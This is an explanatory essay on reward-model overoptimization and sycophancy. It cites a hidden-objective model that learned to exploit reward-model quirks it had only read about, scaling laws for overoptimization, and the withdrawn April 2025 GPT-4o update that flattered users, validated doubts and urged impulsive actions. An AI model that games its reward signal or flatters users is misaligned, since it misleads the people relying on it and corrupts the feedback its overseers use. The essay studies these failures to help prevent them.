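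The hidden-objective model generalised in a more worrying way. Marks and colleagues trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 quirks, and it also exploited the five they had held back. It had learned to do whatever reward models were said to score highly, so it could act on a quirk it had only read about.

### Too much of a good score

Even on familiar prompts, as a language model is optimised against a reward model, higher scores eventually stop indicating better answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that a little optimisation produced summaries people liked more, but with much more optimisation people liked them less, and the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

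Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

One way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. The distance d from the starting model then grows with n:

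d² = log n − (n − 1) / n

They found that the true score, as judged by the large model, closely followed

true score = d (a − b d)

where a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The first term is the benefit of picking better answers, and the second is the growing harm from picking answers that the small model overrates.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a true score of 1, the highest possible. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.2 and a higher predicted score, but the true score falls to 0.66.

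With reinforcement learning, the curve also rose and then fell, though its shape was slightly different. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline. Penalizing drift from the starting model brought no clear benefit beyond that of stopping earlier. The large reward model was a simulated teacher, however, and had the same limitation as those in the robot studies. Its ratings are not affected by fatigue or changing standards, and any weakness it shares with the smaller models would not show up as a decline.

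### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these problems appeared in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

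According to OpenAI, the updated model did more than flatter. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

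A small calculation shows how individually harmless changes can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 0, and each new signal gives the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 3. The weights always sum to 1, and each new signal takes 0.15 of weight from the main one.

| New signals | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
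| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.35 |

A developer who tested each signal separately would see the frank answer score well above the other in every test. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI names only one new reward signal in the real update, but the same arithmetic applies to any change that reduces the main signal's influence.

The clicks are another case of feedback that fits two rules. A thumbs-up for a helpful, friendly answer supports both "be helpful" and "be agreeable". An agreeable answer can also earn a thumbs-up when it is bad advice, because the user clicks before experiencing the consequences. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues include the general danger that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement in their list of the method's known pitfalls.

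OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automatic tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and others worried about its tone, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

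The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. Because the trial tested the model under conditions similar to training, a good result couldn't show which rule the model had learned.

OpenAI's account is unusually detailed for a company explaining its own mistake, but it is an early assessment, hedged with "may have" and "likely". OpenAI reports no experiment in which it removed the clicks and retrained the model, so it is a plausible inference that the clicks caused the sycophancy. The evidence about why the company missed the problem is stronger, because there it is describing its own tests and decisions.

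Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let more users try models before release, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the user trials look good.

### Does the rater need to understand the model?

Someone who trains language models could reply that the rater's ignorance doesn't matter. A dog trainer who misunderstands the dog can ruin its training, but a single rater makes only a few of the many thousands of choices used to train a model. Other raters' choices cancel out that rater's quirks, varied prompts keep the model from learning rules that work in only one context, and tests catch the remaining problems.

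A model can usually still learn from a grader that makes random mistakes. Suppose a grader should give 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones but randomly makes a mistake 20% of the time. Correct answers then average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so the model still learns to prefer correct answers, but more slowly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* claims in its full title that training of this kind is robust to erroneous rewards.

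Mistakes that raters share don't cancel out. If most people slightly prefer to hear that they are right, training the reward model on a million more clicks reinforces the lesson that agreement is good. LMArena visitors also shared a dislike of refusals, and more votes from the same visitors would have strengthened its effect.

Varied prompts help only if the answers also differ in content. Raters for Community Alignment and PRISM, another dataset in Movva and colleagues' study, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that was asked to reflect diverse values, and they differed in content. A developer who wanted to know which values people prefer would have learned much less from PRISM, however well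 its raters understood language models.

Tests are the strongest part of the reply, because the developer can run them without the rater. But somebody has to think of the test, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time without checking for it in the release process.

So raters can probably do without an accurate mental model, as long as developers have one and understand what the ratings mean. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a person's feedback may concern a particular action, a misunderstanding of their goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that an agent shouldn't treat these as interchangeable. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these the user had in mind.

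Developers could test at little expense whether better-informed raters would give better ratings. They could tell half of a group of raters that the model will learn to give more answers like the ones they choose, tell the other half nothing, and train a reward model on each half's choices. If the informed raters were less inclined to reward flattery or punish refusals, a one-sentence explanation would be more useful than many extra ratings.
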